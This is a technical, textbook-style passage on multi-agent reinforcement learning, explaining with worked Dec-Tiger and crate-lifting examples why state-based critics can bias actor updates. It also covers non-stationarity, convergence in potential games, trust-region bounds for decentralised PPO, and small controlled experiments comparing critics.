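Many designers give the critic the simulator's hidden state instead of observation histories, because the state is usually a short list of numbers, which a network can learn from more easily than a growing history. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved for a single agent that this replacement can bias the actor's updates even if the critic has learned its values perfectly. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) extended the result to teams in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

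Agents can reach the same state through many histories, and a state value averages over them. This is a problem because one team may have found out something important on the way to a state while another has not, and the first can expect a higher return.

### Dec-Tiger

Dec-Tiger, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, shows the effect in numbers. Two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and the tiger never moves. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The episode ends when anyone opens a door. The team's rewards are:

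| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens the safe door | 9 |
| One listens, the other opens the tiger's door | −101 |

In their 2024 paper, Lyu and colleagues analysed a simple pair of policies without discounting. Each agent listens twice and then opens the door opposite the side on which it heard the tiger more often, choosing at random if it heard each side once. Each agent then opens the safe door 85% of the time, so both do so with probability 0.7225, both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0225, and they open different doors with probability 0.255. The average reward for opening is

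$$0.7225\cdot 20 + 0.0225\cdot(-50) + 0.255\cdot(-100) = -12.175,$$

and the two rounds of listening bring the value of the whole episode to −16.175.

A state critic receives only the tiger's position. In every episode the agents pass through the same state three times, listening on two occasions and opening doors on the third. The critic's input does not distinguish these occasions, so the value it learns for listening satisfies

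$$Q(s,\text{listen}) = -2 + \tfrac23\,Q(s,\text{listen}) + \tfrac13\,(-12.175),$$

which gives −18.175 for either position of the tiger. Before anyone has listened, the true value is −16.175, so the error is small.

If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there is 0.999, and one more sound cannot change which door either agent opens. Lyu and colleagues give the history value of listening once more as 19.93, which is the expected reward for then opening the right-hand door. This omits the 2-point penalty for listening, which reduces the value to 17.93. The state value is still −18.175, about 36 points too low.

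The one-step advantage shows why such a critic cannot give credit for gathering information. Averaged over the three visits, each state is worth −16.175. Listening does not move the tiger, so the state is the same before and after, and the advantage of listening is

$$\delta = -2 + (-16.175) - (-16.175) = -2,$$

whatever the agents heard. The update includes the cost of listening and never the benefit.

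The state value of opening a door is exact, because the reward depends only on the tiger's position and the two actions. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless used an opening action as their numerical example of bias in the gradient. For an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice, they report an average value of −0.854 from the history critic and 4.465 from the state critic. Their probabilities and rewards give −0.854 for both, so 4.465 is a mistake. The theorem that the example illustrates still holds, because the error in the value of listening also affects the gradient.

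### The argument from two histories

The general proof compares two histories that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state but lead the agents to behave differently, so their true values usually differ. The average state value depends only on the state's probabilities, so it is the same for both histories and cannot equal both true values when they differ.

Dec-Tiger contains such a pair of histories. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door before anyone has listened, and also after agent 1 has heard it on the left and agent 2 on the right. The average state value is −16.175 for both histories, which is correct for the first, but the true value of the second is −52.67. In the second, the agents will listen once more and then open doors. If the tiger is on the left, agent 1 opens the right-hand door with probability 0.925 and agent 2 with probability 0.425, so they open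 different doors 56% of the time.

Baisero and Amato also found a more basic problem, that the value of a state may not be defined. Calculating it requires the probability of each action in that state. In Dec-Tiger, the probability of listening is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third, so the state alone doesn't determine it. A network trained on the state will still produce numbers, but its target can keep shifting with the latest batch of data. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues repaired the definition by weighting each step by its discount factor, which gives the two-thirds in the calculation above. Giving the critic the step number would also make the value well defined. Neither remedy removes the bias, because the value still averages over what the agents have heard.

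### Giving the critic the history as well

The history determines how the agents will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. A critic that receives both can estimate $Q(\mathbf h,s,\mathbf a)$, whose average over the possible states is the ordinary history value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\mid\mathbf h}\big[Q(\mathbf h,s,\mathbf a)\big]=Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a).$$

After four sounds from the left in Dec-Tiger, listening once more is worth 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.999 and 0.001, gives the correct value of 17.93. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ does not depend on the state, so one can average the critic's values over the state first, as the proof for centralised history critics averages over teammates. The actor's average update is therefore the same as with a history critic.

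The price is noise. Combining this with their earlier variance theorem, Lyu and colleagues obtained the ordering

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\mathbf h,s}]\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_{\mathbf h}]\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}[\hat g_i],$$

where the three updates use a history-state critic, a joint-history critic and a local critic. The state adds noise because one joint history can occur in several states with different values.

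A critic that receives only the state has no fixed place in this ordering. If it is unbiased, its update is at least as noisy as the joint-history critic's. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a barista who must serve tea or coffee without knowing which the client wants, earning 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Serving tea is worth 0 given the barista's history, but 1 or −1 given the client's preference, so the state value has a variance of 1 although the barista has learned nothing. A biased state critic may have a less noisy update, as in Dec-Tiger, where the state value of listening never varies. Lyu and colleagues still recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task, since it is unbiased and, in practice, often easier to train than a critic that receives only histories.

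It is less obvious why the state should help at all, because the actor's update needs only the history value. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state serves as a ready-made feature. A network must otherwise infer a distribution over states from a long history, and the true state is one sample from that distribution. They add that any other state drawn from the same distribution would work equally well. This holds when an exact $Q$ multiplies the update directly, but not when the critic's value is a baseline for sampled rewards, because the true state influenced those rewards and a randomly drawn one did not.

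The experiments compared the critics on eight single-agent navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs each. The state critic was competitive on only one task. The history-state critic matched or beat the better of the other two on every task, and only it learned the two tasks in which the agent must first visit a priest to find out which exit leads to heaven.

### Partial signals and imperfect memory

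Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic does not need the full state to give an unbiased update. The agent's history and any signal that depends on the state are enough, even if the signal is the action that a fully informed expert would choose. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state.

Their theorem concerns one agent, but it also applies to a team at any one moment. If agent $i$'s teammates have fixed policies, their histories are just more hidden facts about agent $i$'s environment. A critic for agent $i$ is therefore unbiased if it receives agent $i$'s own history and any combination of the state, the teammates' observations and the teammates' histories. This result requires agent $i$'s own history, so a MAPPO critic that combines the global state with one agent's current observation has no such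 guarantee if the actors use memory.

In practice, actors do not store whole histories either. A recurrent network compresses the history into a memory $z$, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) proved that the state and the actor's memory are enough for an exact critic of a single agent. The action depends on the history only through the memory. The next state depends on the current state and the action, the next observation on the next state, and the new memory on the old memory, the action and the new observation. The state and the memory together therefore determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The memory alone is not enough, because two histories can produce the same memory while the environment is in different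 states.

This means the critic doesn't need its own recurrent network. In tests with one quadrotor chasing another, Louette and colleagues' critic reached the same final return as a history-state critic and learned faster. It was only slightly better than a state-only critic, and only in an arena where a wall could hide the target. The target followed fixed rules, and the proof does not cover a learning opponent with its own memory. For a cooperative team with frozen policies, the same proof steps hold if the critic receives every agent's memory along with the state.

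Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, calculated what the state adds when memory is imperfect. They bounded the error of a critic after a finite amount of training, for a single agent with a fixed rule for updating its memory and a critic that is linear in given features. For a critic that receives only the memory, the bound is a sum of four terms:

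$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The first error comes from limited training and shrinks as the number of updates grows. The second comes from the critic's limited features, and the third from a mismatch between the situations on which the critic trains and those from which it takes its targets. The fourth comes from aliasing, where different histories leave the same memory. This error grows with the distance between the state's probabilities given the full history and those given only the memory.

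In Dec-Tiger, an agent that remembers only the last sound cannot tell "left, left" from "right, left". Given the full history, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 97% in the first case and 50% in the second, but given only the last sound, it is 85% in both. More training does not remove this aliasing error. If the critic also receives the state, the aliasing term disappears, and so does a related term in the bound on the actor's performance.

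These are upper bounds, so a missing term does not prove that the actual error is smaller. The second term may be larger when the critic sees the state, because it has to fit a more detailed function. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that fitting the actor's update to the more detailed advantages can leave a larger residual error. Even so, their analysis weakens the theoretical case for independent learners. The proofs that favour local critics assume complete histories, but the critics in the original IPPO experiments received only recent observations. Those critics can therefore be biased too.

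*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same combination of state and memory to physical robots that must look for information before they act. It uses advantage-weighted regression, in which the actor imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage. During training, the critics receive the state or extra sensor readings, and the actor receives neither.

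### Tasks in which the latest observation is enough

A state critic is unbiased if the state alone determines how the agents will behave. In 2022, Lyu and colleagues gave two conditions that together ensure this: each actor uses only its latest observation, and the state fully determines every observation. The state then determines the probabilities of each agent's actions at this step and all later ones. Every history that leads to a state therefore has the same value there, so averaging over histories introduces no bias.

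Both conditions matter. If observations are partly random, a state critic can introduce bias even when the actor has no memory, because the state value averages over all the observations the actor might have received, not just the one it did receive. Baisero and Amato proved a more restrictive version, in which observations and states match one to one, as they do for a robot with an unobstructed view of its workspace. Earlier researchers had reported success with state critics in that setting.

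Many popular benchmarks nearly meet the conditions. In one standard task, two agents that cannot see each other must meet on a grid, which they can do without memory by going to an agreed square and waiting. In the first version of the StarCraft benchmark, a unit observes everything within a certain radius, so the state determines the observation, and units further away seldom affect what it should do. MADDPG's particle worlds are similar. An actor with memory may still behave differently in the same state, so some bias can remain, but it is probably small. Lyu and colleagues argue that good results on such tasks, including COMA's on StarCraft, led later researchers to adopt state critics without checking whether they suited tasks that require memory.

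### Baseline and target

The state's effect also depends on which of two ways the algorithm uses the critic. Suppose the critic is only a baseline, so that at the end of the episode the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed an action and subtracts $\hat V(s)$. The actor chose its action from its history alone, so for a given history the action is independent of the state. The earlier argument that a baseline cannot bias the update therefore holds for each state separately, however wrong $\hat V(s)$ is, and even if the true state value is undefined. A state baseline reduces the noise if it predicts the return better than the local history does. It does not help in Dec-Tiger, because both states have the same value and the baseline is a constant.

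The bias enters through the other use of the critic, when $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ stands in for the rewards that have yet to arrive. IPPO and MAPPO use the critic in both ways at once. They compute advantages by generalised advantage estimation, the weighted sum of prediction errors described earlier. Writing $x_t$ for whatever the critic receives at step $t$ and collecting the terms that contain the same value gives

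$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}=-\hat V(x_t)+\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\Big[r_{t+l}+\gamma(1-\lambda)\,\hat V(x_{t+l+1})\Big].$$

The first term is the baseline. The later values are targets, each multiplied by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ the targets disappear, and a state critic causes no bias. With $\lambda=0$ the formula becomes the one-step advantage. With the settings Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used for IPPO, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the weights on the later values add up to 0.83 over a long episode, so the critic still has considerable influence as a target.

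In the Dec-Tiger example, the agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listen once more and then open doors. With a state critic, the estimated value of that extra listening is −18.175 for $\lambda=0$, 16.13 for $\lambda=0.95$ and the correct 17.93 for $\lambda=1$. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 removes nearly all the bias here because the reward arrives only one step later. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is weighted by $\lambda^k$ on top of ordinary discounting, and the rest of the estimate comes from the critic's values. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $k=50$, that weight is only 0.08. A state critic can therefore still bias PPO substantially if a team has to find something out long before it can use it.

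Even for critics without bias, the theorems do not rank the two algorithms. Two small games from the previous section show this, if we assume that the reward arrives one step after the action and that there is no discounting. In the partner game, the agent takes action A, which earns 10 with a skilled partner and 4 with a clumsy one. In the Morning Game, agent 1 takes cereal, which earns 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. The informed critic receives the partner's skill in the first game and, once agent 2 has chosen, the drink in the second. Both critics are exact, and the table gives the standard deviation of the number that multiplies the actor's update:

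| Game and critic | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner game, local critic | 0 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Partner game, informed critic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning Game, local critic | 0 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Morning Game, informed critic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the partner game, the hidden fact is settled before the agent acts, so the informed critic can include it in the baseline and cancel its effect. In the Morning Game, the teammate makes its random choice at the same moment as the agent, so the baseline cannot include it. The informed critic passes that choice on to the actor through the target, whereas the local critic averages over it. At $\lambda=0.95$, the informed critic removes all the noise in the partner game and adds about 5% in the Morning Game. Which algorithm has the noisier updates therefore depends on the task and on $\lambda$, even before considering how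 well each critic has learned.

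## Theory of learning while teammates change

The proofs in the last two sections hold the actors fixed while comparing critics. In training, every actor keeps changing, so each agent learns in an environment that its teammates are altering. If all agents can see the state $s$, the transition rule that agent $i$ faces is the environment's own rule averaged over its teammates' policies:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}).$$

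The environment's transition rule $P$ never changes, but agent $i$ experiences it averaged over its teammates' actions, and the weights in that average, $\pi_{-i}$, change whenever a teammate learns. If agents see only part of the state, agent $i$ must also average over what its teammates may have seen, and the probabilities of those observations depend on how the teammates behaved earlier in the episode.

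Suppose two robots have to deliver a crate, and both see where it is. While it is on the floor, each robot lifts or waits. If both lift, the crate goes up, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. Once the crate is up, each robot walks or stops. If both walk, the team earns 10, and otherwise it earns nothing. Robot 1 lifts and walks half the time throughout. Robot 2 starts by lifting 20% of the time and walking 50% of the time, and learns to lift 80% and walk 90% of the time. Without discounting, the values change as follows:

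| Quantity | Before robot 2 learns | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crate goes up when robot 1 lifts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Local value of lifting, for robot 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Joint value of both lifting | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Local value of walking, for robot 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Joint value of both walking | 10 | 10 |

Robot 1's policy is the same in both columns, yet its chance of getting the crate up by lifting has quadrupled.

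### What a critic gains from knowing every action

The argument of Lowe and colleagues that a critic with every agent's actions faces a stationary environment holds for the next state but not for its value:

$$Q(s,\mathbf a)=R(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\sum_{\mathbf a'}\pi(\mathbf a'\mid s')\,Q(s',\mathbf a').$$

The joint policy $\pi$ appears in the second sum because the value of a state depends on what the team will do there. In the crate task, only the joint value of both walking stays fixed, because the episode then ends. The joint value of both lifting rises from 2.5 to 4.5 because robot 2 has become better at the next step. Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out more generally that every critic estimates the return of the current policies, so each policy update leaves every critic at least partly out of date. A critic that learns from its own outdated estimates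 adds further bias.

Knowing the actions still helps because, as in the Morning Game, records from before a teammate changed stay usable. Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG computes the learning target for such a record from the next actions that slowly updated copies of the current actors would choose. Its critic's estimate can therefore move from 2.5 to 4.5 by training on old records.

The centralised critic's learning targets are also less noisy. Suppose both critics already assign a value of 2.5 to a raised crate. Before robot 2 learns, the local critic's target for lifting is 2.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while the centralised critic's target for both robots lifting is 2.5 every time.

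These benefits depend on what the critic receives. Lowe and colleagues allow a critic that receives only the agents' latest observations and actions. If the observations do not determine the state, the next observations can still depend on the policies, even given these inputs. For example, if the robots cannot tell heavy crates from light ones, the chance that a crate is heavy depends on which crates the team tends to pick.

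The argument also does not apply to MAPPO, because its critic estimates $V$ and does not receive actions. In the crate task, where both robots see the state, the critics of IPPO and MAPPO would learn the same values and become outdated at the same time. Under partial observability, MAPPO's critic can have steadier targets because it has more information about what the teammates have seen, but it must still average over what they will do.

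An outdated value biases the actor's update only when the algorithm uses it as a target, and generalised advantage estimation multiplies that bias by $1-\lambda$. Suppose the critic still values a raised crate at 2.5 when the true value is 4.5. Whenever the crate goes up, the estimated advantage of lifting is on average 2 points too low with $\lambda=0$ and 0.1 points too low with $\lambda=0.95$.

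### When independent learners converge

Independent learners can converge even though each one's environment keeps moving. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved this for games in which one function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the change in that agent's expected return equals the change in $\Phi$:

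$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

If all agents share one reward, $\Phi$ is simply the team's expected return.

Because the two changes are equal, the gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy is also the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. If all agents step along their own gradients at once, the team takes a gradient step on $\Phi$. This function stays fixed even though each agent's environment shifts as its teammates learn. The steps must be small because each agent's gradient ignores its teammates' simultaneous updates.

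The climb reaches a nearly flat point after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Leonardos and colleagues then hold each agent's teammates fixed, so that the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. In that problem, a flat point is optimal if the agent has some chance of visiting every state. At the nearly flat point, no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy alone, which makes the point an approximate Nash equilibrium.

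The equilibrium need not be the best one. When agents in the Climb Game start at random, adjust their action probabilities directly and follow exact gradients in small steps, they first move towards $u_3$ and then settle on $u_2$, for a reward of 7 instead of 11. The theorem therefore guarantees that learning converges, but not that it avoids a shadowed equilibrium.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) improved the rate in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*. Their update uses the action value averaged over teammates' policies, which an exact local critic would supply when every agent sees the state. The plain gradient also multiplies this value by how often the team visits the state, so learning is slow in rarely visited states. Without that factor, the number of steps still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ but no longer depends explicitly on the number of states.

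*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to account for how strongly it changes the action probabilities, converges to an equilibrium if the step size is small enough. The method was also faster than the plain gradient in two experiments. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved a convergence rate of $1/\epsilon$, which matches the single-agent case. Their result assumes exact policy values and a clear gap between the best action and the alternatives.

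Most of these rates assume exact gradients, and the bounds grow much faster when agents learn from samples. Leonardos and colleagues' bound then grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, and every agent must keep trying every action with some minimum probability so that the variance of the gradient estimates stays finite. Ding and colleagues obtained a bound of order $1/\epsilon^5$ for values that are linear in given features. Halving the permitted error doubles the bound in the best exact case and multiplies these two sampled bounds by 64 and 32.

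All these results assume that every agent sees the state. Under that assumption, IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm, so the theorems support independent learning but don't show which critic is better. They also assume exact values or estimates from the current policies, which rules out outdated critics.

Under partial observability, the team's expected return is still one function of all the actors, and each actor's exact gradient is still part of that function's gradient. But a flat point reliably indicates an equilibrium only if actors can condition on their complete histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An actor with limited memory can get stuck at a flat point even though it could do better by changing only its own policy. Amato wrote in December 2024 that he knew of no method that learns a globally optimal joint policy for Dec-POMDPs without a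 model of the environment.

### Limiting how far the team moves

PPO clips its updates to approximate a limit on how much a policy may change, called a trust region. The limit comes from a theorem that Schulman and colleagues proved for a single agent in 2015. It concerns a new policy $\tilde\pi$ whose return $J(\tilde\pi)$ the algorithm predicts from data that the old policy $\pi$ collected. If $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ is the prediction, it overstates the return by no more than the following penalty:

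$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\xi\alpha^2.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ is the most probability that the update moves between actions in any state. The predicted gain shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a sufficiently small step in the right direction improves the policy. The proof requires a fixed transition rule, but the transitions an agent faces change as its teammates learn.

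*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) splits the shift in an agent's transitions into one part for each agent's update. In the crate task, suppose robot 1's probability of lifting rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and robot 2's from 0.2 to 0.3. The chance that the crate goes up then increases from 0.10 to 0.18. Robot 1's update accounts for $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ of the increase, and robot 2's for $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. Limiting every agent's update therefore limits the shift that each agent experiences.

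From this, Sun and colleagues derived a bound for agent $k$ in a team of $N$:

$$J(\tilde\pi_k)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{N}U_k(\tilde\pi_j)-\frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big\}.$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the sum of the agents' average policy changes, and $U_k(\tilde\pi_j)$ is the predicted gain from agent $j$'s update. They concluded that improvement is guaranteed if $\alpha$ is small enough, and that a total limit $\delta$ gives each agent a limit of $\delta/N$.

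The bound as printed does not support that conclusion. The predicted gains total at most $2\xi\alpha$, and the penalty is $N\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum. With five agents and $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 495. Smaller steps do not help, because the penalty shrinks only as fast as the maximum gain. The guarantee is lost because the proof substitutes the constant $\xi$ for a term that shrinks with the policy change.

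The rule of dividing the limit by $N$ still follows if we apply the single-agent theorem to the whole team. Sun and colleagues assume that the agents' local observations together determine the state, so the team can be treated as one agent with a joint policy. The joint policy changes by at most the sum of the individual changes, so if each agent stays within $\delta/N$ in every state, the penalty is at most $4\xi\gamma\delta^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a team of any size. The prediction $L$ should then use the product of the agents' probability ratios, but for small steps this differs from the sum of separate predictions only by terms of order $\delta^2$.

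The same limit bounds how outdated a critic can become, because one update can change the value of a state by at most $2\xi\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the limit applies to each agent separately and the designer does not reduce it for larger teams, this bound grows with the number of agents.

Clipping connects these results to IPPO and MAPPO. If an agent's probability ratios stay between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, its policy changes by at most $\epsilon$. For ten agents with $\epsilon=0.1$, these limits add up to 1. Clipping only removes the incentive to move ratios outside the clipping range, so they can still leave it. On a StarCraft map with five agents, Sun and colleagues found ratios above 1.2 with $\epsilon=0.1$. Across maps, the total policy change at a fixed $\epsilon$ grew almost in proportion to the number of agents.

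In experiments by Sun and colleagues, $\epsilon=0.1$ gave better returns than larger values on four maps. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5 or 1, learning soon stalled, especially with 10 or 27 agents. They recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 for teams of that size, while 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight. This fits the predicted effect of team size. But the theorem cannot explain why the steps worked. With $\gamma=0.99$, its penalty exceeds the largest possible gain once the joint policy changes by more than about 0.005, and the measured total changes early in training ranged from under 0.3 to over 0.5.

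Sun and colleagues also clipped the product of all the agents' ratios, which did better than clipping each ratio separately on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. Both versions used the same $\epsilon$, which is a much tighter limit when it applies to the product. If ten agents each raise their ratio to 1.1, the product is 2.6. The advantage may therefore come partly from smaller steps. IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on four maps when $\epsilon$ was 0.1 or 0.05, and Sun and colleagues inferred that the choice of critic may matter less than the limit on policy changes. However, agents' observations in this benchmark include most of the relevant information, so the benchmark is a weak test of the critics.

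Agents can also avoid changing simultaneously by taking turns to learn. Amato describes methods in which one agent learns until it can improve no further while the others stay fixed, and then another learns. If the process stops, the team is at a Nash equilibrium. HAPPO, a variant of PPO, updates the agents one after another, and Kuba and colleagues proved in 2022 that the underlying scheme never makes the team worse if everyone sees the state. Both approaches require coordination during training, so Amato classes them as centralised training even when the critics are local.

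### Outdated critics and noisy updates

A local action-value critic gives steady updates, but they are wrong if the agent's teammates have changed since the critic learned. A centralised critic adapts more easily, but its updates vary with what the teammates do. In the crate task, suppose both critics correctly value a raised crate at 8, and robot 2 has just started lifting 50% of the time instead of 40%. Lifting is now worth 4 to robot 1. A local critic that has not caught up gives 3.2, an error of 0.8 in every sample. The centralised critic gives 8 when robot 2 lifts and 0 when it doesn't, so its estimates have the correct mean but a standard deviation of 4.

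Averaging over more samples reduces the centralised critic's noise but not the local critic's error. With 25 samples in which robot 1 lifts, the centralised critic's average has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{25}=0.8$, the same size as the local critic's error. With 2,500 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 but the local critic's error is still 0.8, so large batches favour the centralised critic. The local critic's error shrinks if that critic trains for longer on new data between actor updates or if the actors take smaller steps, so slowly changing actors favour the local critic.

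The two problems also make each other worse. Lyu and colleagues point out that noisy updates make an actor's policy shift erratically, which makes its teammates' environments less stable and their critics more out of date. Both problems grow with the number of teammates, because each joint value varies with more agents' choices and each local value goes out of date with more agents' updates.

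## Controlled experiments on small tasks

The oldest controlled experiments tested shared information without a separate critic. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter saw the nearest prey only within a limited range, and received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for each step without one.

### Hunters that share what they see

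Tan first gave one hunter a scout, which moved at random, could not catch prey and reported what it saw. The hunter used the scout's report only when it had no prey in sight itself. With a scout it caught prey in fewer steps, and the gain grew with the scout's range of sight. Tan then let two hunters scout for each other, in a task where either could make the capture alone, and compared them with two hunters that shared nothing. The result depended on how far they could see:

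| Range of sight | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Sharing was worse | No difference |
| Middle | No difference | Sharing was better |
| Longest | Sharing was better | Sharing was better |

According to Tan, the harm arose because a short-sighted hunter soon lost the prey it was reporting, so its partner never had time to learn how to reach it.

Sharing mattered more when a capture needed two hunters. Independent hunters headed straight for a prey, and when there were two prey they often chased different ones and failed. Hunters that could also see their partner learned more slowly at first, because the partner's position multiplied the number of situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that saw their partner and also exchanged views of the prey learned slowest at first but performed best by the end.

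Tan's hunters chose actions directly from a table of learned values, so they still needed the shared observations after training. A centralised critic uses extra information only during training. The joint task therefore shows the value of letting agents see or tell each other more, but not whether a better-informed critic would have helped hunters that could not see each other. Extra inputs do increase the experience needed in both cases, because a critic, like the hunters, must be trained on every combination of inputs that it distinguishes.

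In another set of experiments, hunters shared one table, averaged their separate tables from time to time, or passed on recordings of successful hunts. All three methods sped up learning without changing final performance. IPPO with shared weights pools experience in much the same way, so it resembles Tan's cooperating hunters more than his independent ones.

### Two critics on the same tasks

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues compared teams trained with local critics to teams trained with a critic that received the joint history. They kept every actor local. Most comparisons used 20 runs per method.

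The first experiments tested the theory of noise. In the Morning Game, the variance of the updates over 200 runs was zero with local critics and positive with a centralised critic. The Guess Game experiments varied the amount of noise deliberately. Raising the rewards for two right or two wrong guesses from ±10 to ±100 leaves the average value of a random guess at zero but multiplies its variance by 100. This made training with the centralised critic less stable, whereas larger batches had made it more stable. Noise was the main thing that changed in both tests, so they are good evidence that it can do harm by itself, at least in a one-step game.

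The longer tasks gave these results:

| Task | What the team must do | Joint-history critic compared with local critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | Listen for the tiger, then open the safe door together | Worse: the agents stop listening |
| Cleaner | Visit as many new cells as possible in a maze with two separate paths | Worse: both agents take the longer path |
| Antipodal, Cross | Reach target positions without colliding | Some runs fail |
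| Find Treasure | One agent stands on a switch to open a door, and the other fetches the treasure | Some runs fail |
| Capture Target | Stand on a moving target's cell at the same time | Falls behind as the grid grows |
| Move Box | Carry a box together to a near goal (10) or a far one (100) | Same: both choose the near goal |
| Go Together, Merge, Predator and Prey, Small Box Pushing, three easy StarCraft maps | Various | About the same |

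The navigation tasks Antipodal, Cross and Find Treasure give the most direct evidence of instability. The best move is obvious at most steps, and the agents need to coordinate only briefly. Teams with local critics reliably reached the best solution, but some teams with a centralised critic did not. A shadowed equilibrium cannot explain these failures because, according to Lyu and colleagues, the tasks have no inferior equilibrium that could trap the agents. The difference was modest, and in 2024 Lyu and colleagues described it as only slightly more pronounced than on other tasks.

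In Cleaner, the best strategy is for the two agents to split up, so that each earns a point for every new cell along its own path. Lyu and colleagues suggest that while the agents' policies are still shifting, neither covers its own path well. Sending both down the longer path then earns more than splitting up badly, and the team gets stuck doing that. They attribute the shifting to noise from the centralised critic, but they inferred this from the outcome and did not measure the noise in this task.

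In Capture Target, each agent always knows its own position but receives a blurred reading of the target's position 30% of the time. It also slips into a neighbouring cell on 10% of its moves. The team earns 1 point if both agents reach the target's cell together within 60 steps. As Lyu and colleagues enlarged the grid from 4×4 to 12×12, the centralised critic performed worse relative to the decentralised critic. In 2021 they wrote that a larger grid increases the noise from teammates' observations "and nothing else", a phrase they dropped in 2024. But it also raises the number of ways to place two agents and a target from 4,096 to nearly three million, and lowers the chance that two randomly placed agents both stand on the target from 1 in 256 to 1 in 20,736. The centralised critic must therefore learn a much larger function from much rarer rewards, which could also explain the drop. Lyu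 and colleagues also list Capture Target among the tasks on which the two critics perform similarly, so the gap is probably not large.

Several of the ties are weak evidence about critics. In Go Together, both agents observe both positions, so the two types of critic have almost the same information. In Small Box Pushing, one agent can push a box to the goal alone, which earns 100 points and ends the episode. The agents need each other only for the best result, when both deliver a box at the same moment. The StarCraft experiments used easy maps because both methods, in their plain form, failed on the harder ones.

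### Why the agents stopped listening

Dec-Tiger produced the clearest change in behaviour. Agents with local critics learned what Lyu and colleagues call adequate cooperation, while agents with the centralised critic both opened the same door on the first step without listening. Lyu and colleagues argue that noisy updates keep both policies shifting, so the agents are unlikely to open the safe door together. Opening different doors carries a 100-point penalty, so the agents settle on one door to avoid it.

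A team that has learned to listen but not when to wait does better by giving up listening. Opening an agreed door earns 20 or −50 with equal probability, an average of −15, while listening twice and then opening the likelier door, the policy analysed earlier, averages −16.175. If each agent instead opens a door at the third step only after hearing the tiger on the same side twice, and otherwise listens again, the team averages 5.2 over the three steps. Until both agents learn to wait when they are unsure, even a critic without noise can assign a higher value to the agreed door.

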